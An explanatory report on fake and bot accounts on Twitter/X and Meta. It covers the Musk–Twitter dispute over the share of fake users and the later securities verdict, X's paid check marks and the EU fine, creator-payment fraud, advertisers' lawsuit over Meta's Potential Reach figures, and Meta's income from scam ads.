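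Even a good detector with a sensible cut-off overestimates the share of fake accounts when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time about both fakes and real people, and 50 out of 1,000 accounts are fake. It catches 45 of the fakes but also flags 95 of the 950 real people. It therefore flags 14% of the accounts when only 5% are fake, and about two thirds of those it flags belong to real people. If there were no fakes, it would still flag 10%. Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct for this, but Musk gave no error rates with his counterclaims.

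The two effects can also combine. If the same detector is run on only the 300 visible accounts, of which 50 are fake, it catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 25 of the 250 real ones. It therefore flags 23% of the accounts, although fakes are still only 5% of mDAU. The remaining gap between 23% and 33% could come from a low cut-off for flagging accounts, from harmless bots, from accounts outside mDAU, or from many fakes that Twitter's reviewers missed. Nothing in Musk's filing shows which of these explanations is correct.

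His counterclaims also accused Twitter of counting accounts it had already caught. By the end of the first quarter of 2022, Twitter had suspended more than 14 million accounts that had appeared in mDAU during the quarter, up from nearly 5 million a year earlier. It did not remove them from earlier days' counts. But mDAU is an average of daily counts, so an account counted on one day out of 90 adds only a ninetieth of a user. Twitter said these accounts raised the quarterly average of 229 million by less than 1 million. If so, each was counted on about six days or fewer on average, and together they raised mDAU by less than half a percent.

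### What executives had to gain

A low estimate of fake accounts helped Twitter show growth. Its monetizable daily active users (mDAU) rose by 13%, or about 25 million, in the year to the end of 2021. If 10% of these users had been fake instead of 5%, that would have meant another 10.9 million fakes, equal to more than two fifths of that year's growth.

Musk alleged that executives had a personal financial interest too. According to his counterclaims, they missed their financial targets in 2020 and Twitter funded only 32% of their bonus pool. Twitter then added mDAU to the measures that decided bonuses, and in 2021 it funded the whole pool. Twitter denied wrongdoing and called the point irrelevant to the merger.

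Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, argued in a whistleblower complaint made public in August 2022 that executives had good reason to keep bots out of mDAU but little reason to count or remove the bots outside it. Advertisers used mDAU to judge how well their ads worked, and because bots don't buy anything, including them would make Twitter's ads look less effective than a competitor's.

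Techdirt's *Twitter Whistleblowing Report Actually Seems To Confirm Twitter's Legal Argument* argued that Zatko's complaint supported Twitter, because Twitter's filings concerned only the spam within mDAU, and Zatko thought executives wanted to keep spam out of that count. Many people took the complaint as support for Musk instead.

Zatko's claim about mDAU is plausible, but the bonuses created the opposite incentive. A bot counted in mDAU adds to the current quarter's growth, while any damage to advertisers' results appears later and is hard to trace. His claim about bots outside mDAU has better support. Twitter didn't tell investors how many there were, and a spam reply annoys its recipient whether or not the sender counts towards mDAU.

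The revenue at stake also depended on which accounts were fake. Musk's side used Twitter's internal data to divide mDAU into four groups by how many ads they saw.

| Share of mDAU | Ads seen | Estimated revenue per user per month | Estimated revenue per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | None | $0 | $0 |
| 41% | Very few | $0.38 | $107 million |
| 24% | Some | $3.16 | $512 million |
| 7% | Many | $11.55 | $527 million |

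On these figures, the heaviest users made up 7% of mDAU but brought in 46% of the revenue. If fakes were 1% of mDAU, they would account for 6% to 7% of revenue if they all belonged to that group, and none if they all belonged to the group that saw no ads. Twitter objected that Musk had invented the groups and that the same person might see many ads one day and none the next. It did not publish an estimate of what share of its ads fake accounts saw. Musk's side put fakes at about 14% of the accounts that saw any ads, but that estimate has the same problems as the 33%.

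### Who could check

To make his offer more attractive, Musk waived due diligence, the inspection of a company's books that usually comes before a purchase. The agreement he signed in April 2022 did not mention fake accounts. Twitter promised in it that its recent filings were accurate, but Musk could withdraw over an error only if it seriously damaged the business.

Musk began asking for evidence two weeks later. His lawyers wrote in their brief that Twitter's written answer of May 12 was four sentences long, and they quoted a Twitter employee who predicted that "he will hate this". Twitter later provided a six-page memorandum and access to the Firehose. According to Musk, it also told him that he could not repeat its analysis with the Firehose alone, because the analysis required private data. Twitter told the court that it had given him the reviewers' verdict on every account they sampled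 over a certain period. Those verdicts would let him check Twitter's arithmetic, but not whether the reviewers had judged each account correctly.

Elon Musk announced on July 8 that he was ending the deal, and Twitter sued in Delaware to make him complete it. The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, refused his broadest request for data. According to Fox Business' *Judge orders more document production in Musk-Twitter suit*, she called it "absurdly broad" because it could have covered "trillions upon trillions of data points". But she ordered Twitter to hand over information on the 9,000 accounts it had reviewed for the last quarter of 2021. On September 20, Twitter produced another 900 gigabytes of data, including 15 million combinations of accounts and the internet addresses they had used.

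With that data, Musk's experts could have reviewed the same accounts and compared their results with Twitter's, which would have been far better evidence than a Botometer score. The case ended before they had to present such a comparison in court. Musk agreed in early October to pay the full price, and the purchase closed on October 28.

Musk gave in soon after receiving the data, but this is weak evidence that the data supported Twitter, because proof that 10% of mDAU was fake would not necessarily have released him from the contract. He later testified that he went ahead with the purchase because the Delaware judge was "extremely biased" against him, according to The D&O Diary's *Jury in Rare Securities Suit Trial Finds Musk Misled Twitter Investors* (2026). The takeover gave him control of the private data, but bots remained a problem on the platform, which he renamed X.

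### *Pampena v. Musk*

Musk's tweets about bots cost some of Twitter's shareholders money. On May 13, 2022, he tweeted that his deal to buy Twitter was "temporarily on hold" until he received evidence for Twitter's 5% estimate, and the share price fell 9.7%. Giuseppe Pampena, a shareholder, sued him that October. The case eventually covered investors who sold between May 13 and October 4, when news that Musk would complete the purchase sent the price up by more than 20%. They argued that he had used bots as an excuse to push the price down and get a better deal.

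The trial began in San Francisco on March 2, 2026, and the jury reached a split verdict on March 20. Reports of the verdict differ. In *Jury Finds Musk Liable for False Tweets in Twitter Fraud Case*, Chakraborty first writes that the investors won on their claim of a scheme to defraud them, but when she goes through the verdict form question by question, she reports that the jury answered "no" on that claim. The "no" is correct, since both Musk's lawyers and the trial judge, Charles Breyer, cite the verdict form as rejecting the scheme claim.

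| Claim | Jury, March 2026 | Judge, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 tweet that the deal was "temporarily on hold" | Liable | Upheld |
| May 16 remark that fakes were probably about 20% of users | Not liable | Not at issue |
| May 17 tweet that repeated the 20% and said the deal "cannot move forward" | Liable | Overturned |
| Scheme to defraud investors | Not liable | Not at issue |

The jury did not decide how many of Twitter's accounts were bots, so its verdicts don't establish whether the 20% figure was correct. It cleared Musk over the May 16 remark, which Michigan Public (2026) reports the jury considered an opinion. It found against him over the May 17 tweet, but that tweet also contained claims about the deal.

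The judge's reasons for upholding the verdict on the May 13 tweet had little to do with bots either. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2026) relies on evidence that the deal was never on hold, which made the tweet false regardless of how many Twitter users were bots. One of Musk's bankers at Morgan Stanley testified that nobody had told her team to stop work, and Twitter's finance chief said the same about his side.

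Breyer did consider the number of bots when he assessed whether Musk had known that he was misleading people. Musk had testified that even before signing he thought spam was "running rampant" and that Twitter had more bots than it reported. He also knew that mDAU consisted mostly of people who left no public trace, yet he kept comparing it with the bots he could see. Breyer concluded that a jury could reasonably find that bots were a pretext. That conclusion concerns Musk's honesty and doesn't settle whether Twitter's reviewers were good at spotting fakes.

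Musk's lawyers reasonably replied that "temporarily on hold" meant he would not complete the purchase until he had the data, which was true, and that investors were right to worry about a deal in dispute. They cited a text he had sent his banker on May 8, five days before the tweet, saying the deal should not go ahead if there were "massive gaping issues" with the user count. Breyer accepted that some of the evidence favored Musk but held that the jury was entitled to weigh it differently.

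Breyer overturned the verdict on the May 17 tweet because the investors had not proved that it cost them money. The share price had not reacted to it, and their own expert, David Tabak, had declined to say that it kept the price down. Breyer refused to order a new trial. Musk's lawyers had argued that the jury was biased, partly because it wrote one of its daily damages figures, $4.20, in blue ink. Claims Journal's *Musk Rips Twitter Verdict, Claims Jury's $4.20 'Joke' Mocked Him* (2026) reports that one of them called this a "joke" at Musk's expense. The number 420 is slang for cannabis, and Musk has often joked about it himself. Breyer noted that the jury had also used blue ink elsewhere on the form.

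The jury estimated how far the share price was below its proper level on each trading day, from roughly $3 to $8 a share, but did not set total damages. A lawyer for the investors put the total at about $2.5 billion, according to Reuters' *US judge rejects Elon Musk's bid to set aside Twitter fraud verdict* (2026), while The D&O Diary quotes an estimate of $2.6 billion. Either would be more than 140 times Ashley Madison's full $17.5 million judgment, although the investors' case was about a buyer's tweets, not fake accounts that a platform had made or tolerated.

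In an appeal filing on November 23, 2026, Musk argued that nothing linked the fall in Twitter's shares to anything false in the May 13 tweet, and that Breyer should not have let the investors sue as a group (The News International, *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court*, 2026).

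## X: paid check marks, creator payments and bots

In November 2022, twelve days after buying Twitter, Musk began selling its blue check mark. Since 2009 Twitter had given the mark to well-known people and organisations after confirming who they were. Now anyone could buy it for $7.99 a month. Musk presented the change partly as a matter of fairness, calling the old arrangement a "lords & peasants system". The company also told EU regulators that it had wanted to reduce fake and untrustworthy accounts, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025).

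### Why a fee deters some bots and not others

A monthly fee of $7.99 per account would cost a person with one account about $96 a year and someone who runs a thousand bots about $96,000. Operators of the 10.9 million fake accounts that Twitter's 5% estimate allowed for would have paid about $87 million a month to subscribe them all, and many would have given up instead.

The subscription is optional, however, so bots can operate without one, and the fee could limit them only through ranking. In December 2022 the company announced that it would rank subscribers higher in replies and search results, which it said would make scams and bots less visible. If paid accounts fill the top of every conversation, few people scroll down to the accounts without subscriptions, whether those belong to bots or honest users. A bot whose owner pays also gets the higher ranking.

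The owner of a fake account will pay as long as the extra visibility brings in more than the fee. A bot that earns 50 cents a month from junk links isn't worth an $8 monthly subscription. A romance scammer who takes $6,800 from one victim, the average loss reported to the FTC in 2018, could pay for about 850 months. A government trying to influence an election doesn't need to earn anything back. A former Twitter employee told the European Commission in an interview that charging for accounts "drives up the costs" of some spam, but that Twitter also attracts "cost-insensitive actors" for whom $8 is trivial. A fee is therefore likely to remove the least profitable fakes and leave the more dangerous ones with check marks.

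The cost to a bot's owner also depends on how quickly the company suspends the account. A monthly fee of $7.99 works out to about 27 cents a day if the account lasts a month and $2.66 a day if it lasts three days, unless the company refunds the rest. Good detection therefore makes the fee a stronger deterrent, but the fee gives the company a reason to detect less, because the bot's owner is now a paying customer. By the estimates of Musk's side in 2022, a bot that pays $7.99 a month brings in at least 21 times as much as most daily users did through advertising.

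### Who bought the check mark

Within two days of the launch, impersonators of Donald Trump, LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly had check marks, and Twitter stopped selling the marks. Its staff had warned of such abuse in an internal document. When sales resumed in December 2022, buyers needed an account at least 90 days old, a confirmed phone number and no recent changes to their profile.

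Twitter became X in July 2023, and its subscription became X Premium. Since October 2023 X has sold three versions, Basic, Premium and Premium+, each boosting the subscriber's replies more than the one before. The two more expensive versions include the check mark. Subscribers can prove their identity with a government document, but X doesn't require it.

X told the European Commission that staff looked at every application to some degree. From the number of accounts reviewers had handled, and assuming they spent 40 to 60 hours a week on this task, the Commission calculated an average of 53 to 79 seconds per account. The true figure is lower if they had other duties. A minute may be long enough to spot an account impersonating a celebrity such as LeBron James, but it is not long enough to establish that an unknown person exists. X's rules also allow anonymous and fictional accounts to have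 the check mark.

It is much harder to say how many paid accounts are bots. The European Commission cites a 2023 study by Madelyne Xiao and colleagues, who used data on 2.85 million accounts and found that those promoting cryptocurrencies more commonly gained a check mark after it went on sale. This would be expected if people with something to sell are the most willing to pay. But real people promote cryptocurrencies too, so the finding does not show what share of subscribers are fake.

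The Commission's other evidence consists mainly of individual cases. In one, a traveller wrote to what looked like a booking company's official account on X to complain about a missing refund. The account had a check mark, but it was a fake run by fraudsters. An independent researcher also published six analyses of fraud involving paid check marks between May 2023 and May 2024. These cases show that fake accounts can get check marks, but not how often they do. X made counting them harder by restricting researchers' access to public data, a restriction the Commission also found illegal.

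Paid check marks could leave readers worse off even if X is right that accounts with them are less likely to be fake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of paid accounts and 5% of free ones are fake, but that readers are five times as likely to believe a fake with a check mark. A randomly chosen paid account would then be twice as likely as a free one to deceive them. Ranking widens the gap because it shows readers more of the paid accounts.

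### The European Commission's decision

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million (about $140 million). PBS News' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) reports that this was the first finding of non-compliance under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The check mark accounted for €45 million. The other €75 million was for X's poor public database of advertisements and its treatment of researchers.

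The European Commission objected more to X calling accounts verified than to X charging for the check mark. X had kept almost the same check mark and the words "This account is verified" but had dropped most of the checks required to get them. A user reading replies had to click three times to find out what the check mark now meant. Facebook and Instagram also sell check marks, but they require buyers to show government photo ID. X also moved subscribers' replies up without telling readers that the subscribers had paid for the position.

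X had acknowledged in its risk assessment that some users might mistake the check mark for proof of identity, and it told the Commission it had never researched how users understood the mark. More than half of respondents to a survey by Xiao and colleagues wrongly thought the mark still required proof of identity.

X replied that the survey was small, American and too close to the launch, and that its help pages and wide press coverage had explained the change. Germany's regulator had told the Commission early in the investigation that those pages were clear. X also pointed out that the old system had verified some fake accounts in 2021. The criticism of the survey is fair, since users may have learned more by 2025. From May to September that year, X showed users across Europe a banner about the mark, which it said received over 90 million unique impressions. But the Commission observed that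 each user saw the banner only once, while the word "verified" remained.

The Commission's decision leaves open whether charging reduces the number of bots. The Commission did not accept that this had been X's purpose. It wrote that reducing bots "might be a reasonable and even desirable approach" but was irrelevant to the case, because X was vouching for each account individually. X may therefore keep charging, but it must stop describing people as verified when it has not reliably checked them, explain the mark more prominently, and end "misleading algorithmic amplification" of accounts that have it. The last requirement could matter most for bots, since the fee was supposed to reduce their number through ranking.

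The €45 million fine is about what 243,000 subscribers would have paid at $7.99 a month over the 27 months the violation had lasted. X has more than 100 million users in the EU, so it would have taken in more than the fine if one in 400 of them had subscribed for that period. Some subscribers would have paid for other features even with an honest label, so only part of that income came from the deception.

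X, its parent companies and Musk went to court. heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three cases, all dated February 16, 2026. In one, X.AI Holdings argues that the Commission stretched a rule about users' decisions to cover their general perception of the service, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). X still paid the fine, although it could have provided a financial guarantee instead, TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reported in March.

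It also proposed changes to the check mark that month, according to *X offers changes to blue checkmarks to EU* (The News, 2026). In July the Commission accepted a plan from X and gave the company six months to carry it out, subject to an independent audit, according to *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (The Star, 2026). That may not have settled the dispute over the check mark, because the December decision required an audited plan only for the advertising database and researchers' access. Two weeks after the announcement, Samyn and Rossetti warned in *Renting credibility* (2026), written on behalf of the European consumer organisation BEUC, that scammers could exploit confusion about the mark, but they thought the way X's algorithm treated it was the greater danger.

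### When X paid for engagement

The owner of a paid account could also recover the fee from X. Its Creator Revenue Sharing programme gave members a share of X's revenue based on the engagement their posts attracted. Someone with several accounts could use some of them to like, repost and reply to posts from the others. These reactions had little value before the programme, but now they could increase a payment. They could also make a post look popular enough to attract real readers.

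X says this happened with a group of Bitcoin accounts. On September 17, 2026, it sued Vivek Kumar Sen, Zamyang Sherpa and unnamed others in the High Court in London. The claim, described in *Elon Musk's X Sues Bitcoin Account Network* (Torpey, 2026), concerns six accounts, including @Vivek4real_ and @Bitcoin_Teddy, that joined the payment programme between August 2023 and February 2026. X alleges that they posted the same news within minutes of each other, in one case within 11 seconds, and that at least three supporting accounts added replies such as "Massive" and "Bullish".

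X put the payouts at £207,384 or more, about $278,000. At $7.99 a month, subscriptions for all nine accounts over three years would have cost about $2,600, less than 1% of the payouts, and even at five times the price they would have cost less than 5%. A fee low enough for ordinary users to accept could not have deterred an operation that earned this much.

Payment records helped X connect the accounts. According to Torpey, X found that the accounts shared devices and cookies, and that a payment profile in the name "Stefan Mann" used Sen's bank account and email address. Some of the Premium subscriptions had billing addresses in Delaware, although X says both men live in Lancashire. X did not suspend the accounts until August 18, 2026, three years after the first one joined the programme. Checking that a card and bank account are valid can confirm that somebody is paying, but it doesn't reveal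 how many other accounts that person runs.

The two men did not respond to the lawsuit, and X won a default judgment on November 20. The court has not tested X's evidence or decided what the men owe, and they had seven days after receiving the judgment to ask the court to set it aside or change it, according to CFi.CN's *马斯克X胜诉比特币刷量机器人 警告诈骗者勿惹X* (2026). The headline refers to bots, but people copying and pasting could also have done most of what X alleges.

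The case shows that fakes can cost a platform money, though perhaps less than the headline figure of £207,384. Torpey describes the money for creators as a "finite" pool. If X would have paid out the same total anyway, most of the £207,384 came from honest creators, who received smaller shares. X's clearest loss is the £75,000 or more it has spent, or expects to spend, investigating the scheme and shutting it down. X also argues that the accounts filled the timeline with poor material and made the programme less attractive to honest members.

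X closed the programme to new members in August 2026 and stopped adding to members' earnings on September 7. Its replacement, Original Content Rewards, defines original work more narrowly and counts only "qualified impressions", which are views by Premium users on the Home timeline. Views from bots without Premium no longer earn anything, so anyone who wants to be paid for bot views has to buy subscriptions for the bots.

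Whether that is enough depends on how X divides the money. Suppose it pays out a quarter of its Premium income in proportion to views. The average subscriber's $7.99 then produces about $2 for creators. A fake subscriber that views only its owner's posts, and as many of them as the average subscriber views in total, earns the owner about $2 of the fee back. If it views more than four times as many, the owner makes a profit, unless X limits how much one viewer can contribute. X would keep three quarters of the fee in either case, and honest creators would bear most of the loss.

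## Facebook's audience figures and the advertisers' lawsuit

Unlike fake viewers on X, who had to look at posts before anyone earned money from them, a fake account on Facebook could bring in money without seeing an ad. It could do this by making an audience look bigger to an advertiser deciding how much to spend. Advertisers have been suing Facebook's owner, Meta, over inflated audience figures since August 2018, and no jury has heard the case yet.

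### Accounts described as people

Most advertisers buy space on Facebook and Instagram through a tool called Ads Manager, where they choose whom to reach by criteria such as age, location and interests. While they planned a campaign, Meta showed them its "Potential Reach", which it described as an estimate of how many people the ad could reach. In the appeals court opinion *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Sidney Thomas (2024) explains that the number was an estimate of accounts rather than people.

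For an American advertiser, Potential Reach started at 200 to 250 million and changed as the advertiser narrowed the audience. A colored dial showed whether the audience was "fairly broad", "defined" or "too specific".

Accounts outnumber people because some people have several, businesses and clubs have their own, and some accounts are fake. If a hypothetical advertiser's target group contains 100,000 people, 8,000 of whom have a second account, and 4,000 fake accounts also match the description, Potential Reach would be 112,000. Fake accounts therefore cause only part of any inflation in Potential Reach. Duplicates do less harm than fakes because each belongs to a possible customer, even though that customer is counted twice.

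Meta did try to narrow the gap. It removed fake accounts, tried to count a person's Facebook and Instagram accounts as one, and from March 2019 limited its audience figures to accounts that had seen an ad in the previous 30 days. That last change would exclude abandoned fake accounts but not active ones.

### How a bigger audience could raise prices

Meta charges for the ads it shows or the clicks they receive, not for Potential Reach, so the effect the advertisers allege is indirect. An advertiser who wanted to reach half of the invented group above would budget for 56,000 people instead of 50,000, or 12% more. Meta sells ad space by auction, so if many advertisers raise their budgets, prices rise for everyone, including advertisers who never looked at Potential Reach.

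Meta earned about $40 billion from advertising in 2017, according to *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, a page by Cohen Milstein, the law firm that represents the advertisers. If inflated audience estimates had raised every advertiser's budget by 2%, and the amount of ad space had stayed the same, nearly $800 million of that revenue would have come from the inflation.

The 2% is only an illustration, and the real effect could be much smaller. Many advertisers base their spending on their sales. Once a campaign is running, they can see how many views and clicks it gets and cut the budget if the results disappoint. An advertiser might also respond to a large Potential Reach by choosing a narrower audience and spending the same amount.

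### What Meta's employees wrote

The best evidence that Potential Reach affected revenue comes from internal messages, which the advertisers' lawyers quote in Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025). One message called the figure "arguably the single most important number" in the tool for creating ads. In another, somebody at Meta wrote that if the company had overstated the number of real people in some groups, "there is no question that impacted budget allocations".

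The brief alleges that Meta considered a model that would have reduced the inflation but decided against it because of the "revenue impact". The product manager for Potential Reach replied that this was "revenue we should have never made". Other employees suggested telling advertisers plainly that the figure measured accounts. The chief revenue officer allegedly objected that the "people-based narrative" was central to what Meta was selling. The lawyers also say that Meta never switched on tools it had added to its software that would have filtered out many fake and duplicate accounts.

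Lawyers chose these extracts to win a case, and the brief gives few dates and little of the surrounding conversation. Even so, the messages about revenue are hard to reconcile with Meta's position that the advertisers in the case did not use Potential Reach to set their budgets. If managers expected a more accurate figure to reduce revenue, they must have believed that advertisers considered it. They were making a forecast in an internal argument, though, and could have been wrong.

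Alex Schultz, Meta's vice president of analytics, wrote in the messages that fake and duplicate accounts made up more than 10% of the company's overall "people" number, but the quotation does not include a separate figure for fakes.

Estimates of the total inflation vary widely. The first complaint drew on research by an industry organization, the Video Advertising Bureau, which found that Facebook's estimated audience was larger than the population in every U.S. state. The advertisers also alleged that Potential Reach for people aged 18 to 34 in Chicago was about four times the number who had Facebook accounts. Their statistician, Charles Cowan, later estimated much lower inflation, averaging roughly 35% to 50% in the United States and at least 10% for any targeted campaign. All of these estimates include duplicates as well as fakes.

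### Meta's defense and the 2024 ruling

Two former advertisers lead the lawsuit. DZ Reserve, an online retailer that has since closed, spent more than $1 million on 740 campaigns, while Cain Maxwell, who sold firearm mounts online, spent about $379 on 11. They accuse Meta of fraudulent misrepresentation, fraudulent concealment and unfair competition under California law. Section 230 is not an obvious defense, because Potential Reach was Meta's own statement.

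Meta replies that it told advertisers the figure was an estimate, that they did not rely on it, and that they were not harmed because they paid only for ads that ran. The last point is a good argument against the idea that Meta billed advertisers for the whole of Potential Reach. It does not rebut the claim about auction prices, because an advertiser can receive every click it is billed for and still overpay for them.

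The advertisers need several experts to prove that claim. Greg Allenby ran a conjoint survey, which measures how much each feature of a product affects people's choices by asking them to choose between different versions. He found that inflated Potential Reach increased demand for ads. Another expert explains how higher demand raises auction prices, and a third calculates the damages. Both of these steps rely on the survey, so they are wrong if it is, and people may answer a survey differently from the way they spend their own money.

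Meta's change of method in March 2019 could be used to test, from real spending, whether advertisers relied on Potential Reach. The new rule could only lower the figure, and it presumably lowered it more for some audiences than for others. If advertisers relied on it, those who saw the biggest drops should have cut their budgets the most. Advertisers change their budgets for many other reasons, but Meta has the records to compare millions of campaigns, so an effect of any size should be visible.

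In March 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled two to one that the advertisers could sue Meta for damages as a group. Meta had argued that they could not, because every campaign had its own Potential Reach and its own gap between accounts and people. Judge Thomas wrote that the alleged misrepresentation, the use of the word "people" for a count of accounts, was the same for every advertiser, and that whether it mattered to a reasonable advertiser was a question for trial. The court did not decide whether Meta had committed fraud.

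Thomas was not persuaded by Meta's disclosures either. In 2017 Meta had added a note that its estimates were "not designed to match population or census estimates", and in 2020 it added that they depended partly on how many accounts each person used. Thomas held that only a clear statement that Potential Reach measured accounts would have corrected the impression that it measured people.

Danielle Forrest, the judge who dissented on this point, thought that counting accounts was misleading only if the result differed significantly from the number of people. A court would have to examine that campaign by campaign, since advertisers had different aims and saw different disclosures. She noted that only 1.2% of U.S. ads were bought with a Potential Reach near the default of 200 to 250 million, the range in which Cowan had found inflation of at least 33%. Her argument is strong on harm, because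 a seller looking for clicks from a few thousand hobbyists may not care whether the audience is 10% smaller. It is weaker on whether Meta misled advertisers, since Meta could have written "accounts" in every case without knowing how far that number differed from the number of people.

All three judges agreed to send the advertisers' request for an injunction back to the lower court, because it was unclear whether DZ Reserve or Maxwell still had a business to advertise.

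### A trial postponed by arbitration

The Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in January 2025, and the trial judge, James Donato, set a jury trial for October 14. On August 21, Meta asked him to send most of the class to arbitration, where a private arbitrator rather than a court decides each dispute. Meta's advertising terms had included an arbitration clause since May 2018. Donato refused in September and cancelled the trial when Meta appealed.

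He ruled against Meta again on December 2, finding that it had given up its right to arbitration by waiting seven years to invoke it. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Force Advertisers To Arbitrate Claims Over Inflated Metrics* (2025) quotes him as saying that Meta had fought the case in two federal courts "while staying silent about the arbitration agreement". Meta appealed the next day, and the case in his court is on hold until the Ninth Circuit decides, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts.

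MediaPost's *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid* describes the arguments in that appeal. Meta says that by fighting DZ Reserve and Maxwell in court, it did not give up its rights against advertisers the lawsuit does not name. This has some logic, because they were not part of the case until Donato approved the class in 2022. But Meta waited more than three years after that to raise the arbitration clause. In November 2026, Cohen Milstein still listed the lawsuit among its current cases.

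The appeal could decide whether most of the advertisers recover anything. Their lawyers say 11 million advertisers overpaid by billions of dollars. If the total were $2 billion, the average overpayment would be about $180, and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer for a private arbitration over that. For Maxwell, a 5% overcharge would come to about $19. Meta could afford to lose $2 billion, which is roughly three days' revenue at the rate it reported for early 2026, but avoiding a class action could save it nearly all of that.

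### How a billion removals can leave 5%

In a report for the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) said it took action against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Yet it estimated that fake accounts made up only about 4% of Facebook's daily users in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. To illustrate, if Facebook had 2 billion daily users, 5% would be 100 million, less than a tenth of the number Meta acted against in the fourth quarter.

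These figures are compatible because one counts removals over three months and the other counts fakes active on a typical day. Removing 1.1 billion accounts in a quarter works out to about 12 million a day. If 100 million fakes are active on a typical day and their number is fairly steady, the average fake is active on only about eight days before it disappears. Some presumably last for years, so most must disappear much sooner, and many may never enter the daily count.

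Suppose that people create 1.1 billion fake accounts every quarter and that Meta catches 1.09 billion of them at registration, before they count as active users. The other 10 million survive for an average of ten quarters, or two and a half years. Eventually 100 million fakes would be active at any one time, even though Meta catches more than 99% of them immediately. Removing the survivors in half the time would halve the number of fakes that users and advertisers encounter, but would hardly change the number Meta removes each quarter.

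The number of fake accounts Meta removes depends mainly on how many fakes people try to create. One spammer whose software opens a million accounts can add a million to the total without reaching any users. Meta removed fewer accounts in late 2025 than in the first quarter of 2022, when it removed 1.6 billion. That could mean that fewer people were trying to create fakes or that Meta was missing more of them.

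### The estimate Meta gives investors

Meta gives investors a broader estimate covering Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp together. Meta (2026) reported an average of 3.58 billion "daily active people" across the four in December 2025. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026, Meta estimated that less than 5% of daily active people consisted solely of "violating" accounts, such as bots and spam accounts. Five percent of 3.58 billion is about 179 million.

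To estimate the number of people, Meta uses machine learning models that look for accounts belonging to the same person, based on clues such as shared devices, internet addresses and similar user names. It adjusts the models to fit user surveys and puts the likely error at about 3%, or about 107 million people. To estimate the share of violating accounts, reviewers examine a limited sample, as Twitter's reviewers did. They can see less activity on WhatsApp because it is encrypted.

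| Figure | Latest value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts acted against | 1.1 billion in Q4 2025 | Facebook, over three months |
| Fake share of daily users | About 5% in Q4 2025 | Facebook |
| Violating share of daily users | Under 5% in Q4 2025 | People on all four apps who have only violating accounts |

The word "solely" excludes many fake profiles from Meta's estimate. If Meta links 50 fake profiles to a scammer who also has an honest account, it counts one genuine person and no violating ones. This method is reasonable for estimating how many people use the apps, but it is little help in estimating how many fake profiles those people will encounter. Meta gives no separate percentage for duplicate accounts alongside its estimate of people, so investors cannot work out how far accounts outnumber people.

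Meta's attempt to count people for investors is also relevant to the lawsuit, because it shows that a company can at least try to merge duplicate accounts. In Meta's defense, a model that is accurate to within 3% worldwide could be much less accurate for an audience an advertiser might choose, such as women under 30 in one town. However, Meta could have labeled the number "accounts" without using a model.

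### What outsiders can check

Anybody can compare an audience estimate with a census, as the Video Advertising Bureau did, but this detects only estimates that exceed the population. Suppose a city has 100,000 residents aged 18 to 34, of whom 70,000 use Facebook, and Meta estimates an audience of 95,000. The estimate is 36% too high, but the comparison would miss the error because the figure is still below the population. Even an estimate above the population doesn't prove there are fake accounts, since duplicate accounts and visitors could explain it. Advertisers can measure their own clicks and sales, but a click without a sale may come from a fake account or from a person who changed their mind.

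Changes over time are also difficult to interpret. Meta said its estimate of violating accounts had increased because it changed its method in the fourth quarter of 2025. The estimate for Facebook alone rose from 4% to 5% in the same quarter, which may also reflect the new method or may reflect a real increase in fakes. Applying the old and new methods to the same sample would show how much the change in method mattered, but only Meta has the sample. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta said it would start using AI tools to help measure how common violating content is. If it uses them for fake accounts too, later figures will be even harder to compare with earlier ones.

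Outsiders also cannot see how often reviewers mistake a fake for a real person, or how many ads the surviving fakes receive. Meta's totals do not show how long each fake was active before its removal, either. Meta could publish this information without exposing anyone's private data by dividing its removals into accounts it caught within an hour, a day, a month and a year. An advertiser could then tell whether Meta had removed a billion fakes almost immediately or had left many of them in the audience for months.

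## Meta's income from scam advertisements

Scammers who buy advertisements pay Meta directly, so Meta loses revenue when it removes them. Fake accounts that inflate its audience figures earn it money only if the higher figures lead advertisers to spend more. In late 2025, Reuters described internal documents in which Meta's managers estimated how much revenue the company would lose by removing scam advertisers and discussed how much of that loss to accept.

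Many of these advertisers hide behind fake accounts. To buy most ads, a customer needs only a user account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate. Propellerfish, a London consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found that widespread fake and stolen accounts made it easy for fraudulent advertisers to disguise themselves. Other scammers may advertise under their own names, so the sums below cover more than fake accounts.

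### What Meta's staff estimated

The articles, by Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham, won a Pulitzer Prize and are available on the Pulitzer Prizes website. In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal gambling and other banned products. Meta's staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads that show clear signs of fraud, and that these alone brought in about $7 billion a year.

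The 15 billion figure is the number of times an ad appears on somebody's screen, or about four a day for each person who uses Meta's apps. Meta earned just over a tenth of a cent each time, but the income came to about 4% of its revenue.

According to a presentation from December 2024, scammers made another 22 billion attempts a day without paying Meta, using methods such as hoax dating profiles and fraudulent classified ads. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Staff hoped to reduce that share to 75%. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* mistakenly applies the 96% to reports of scam ads.

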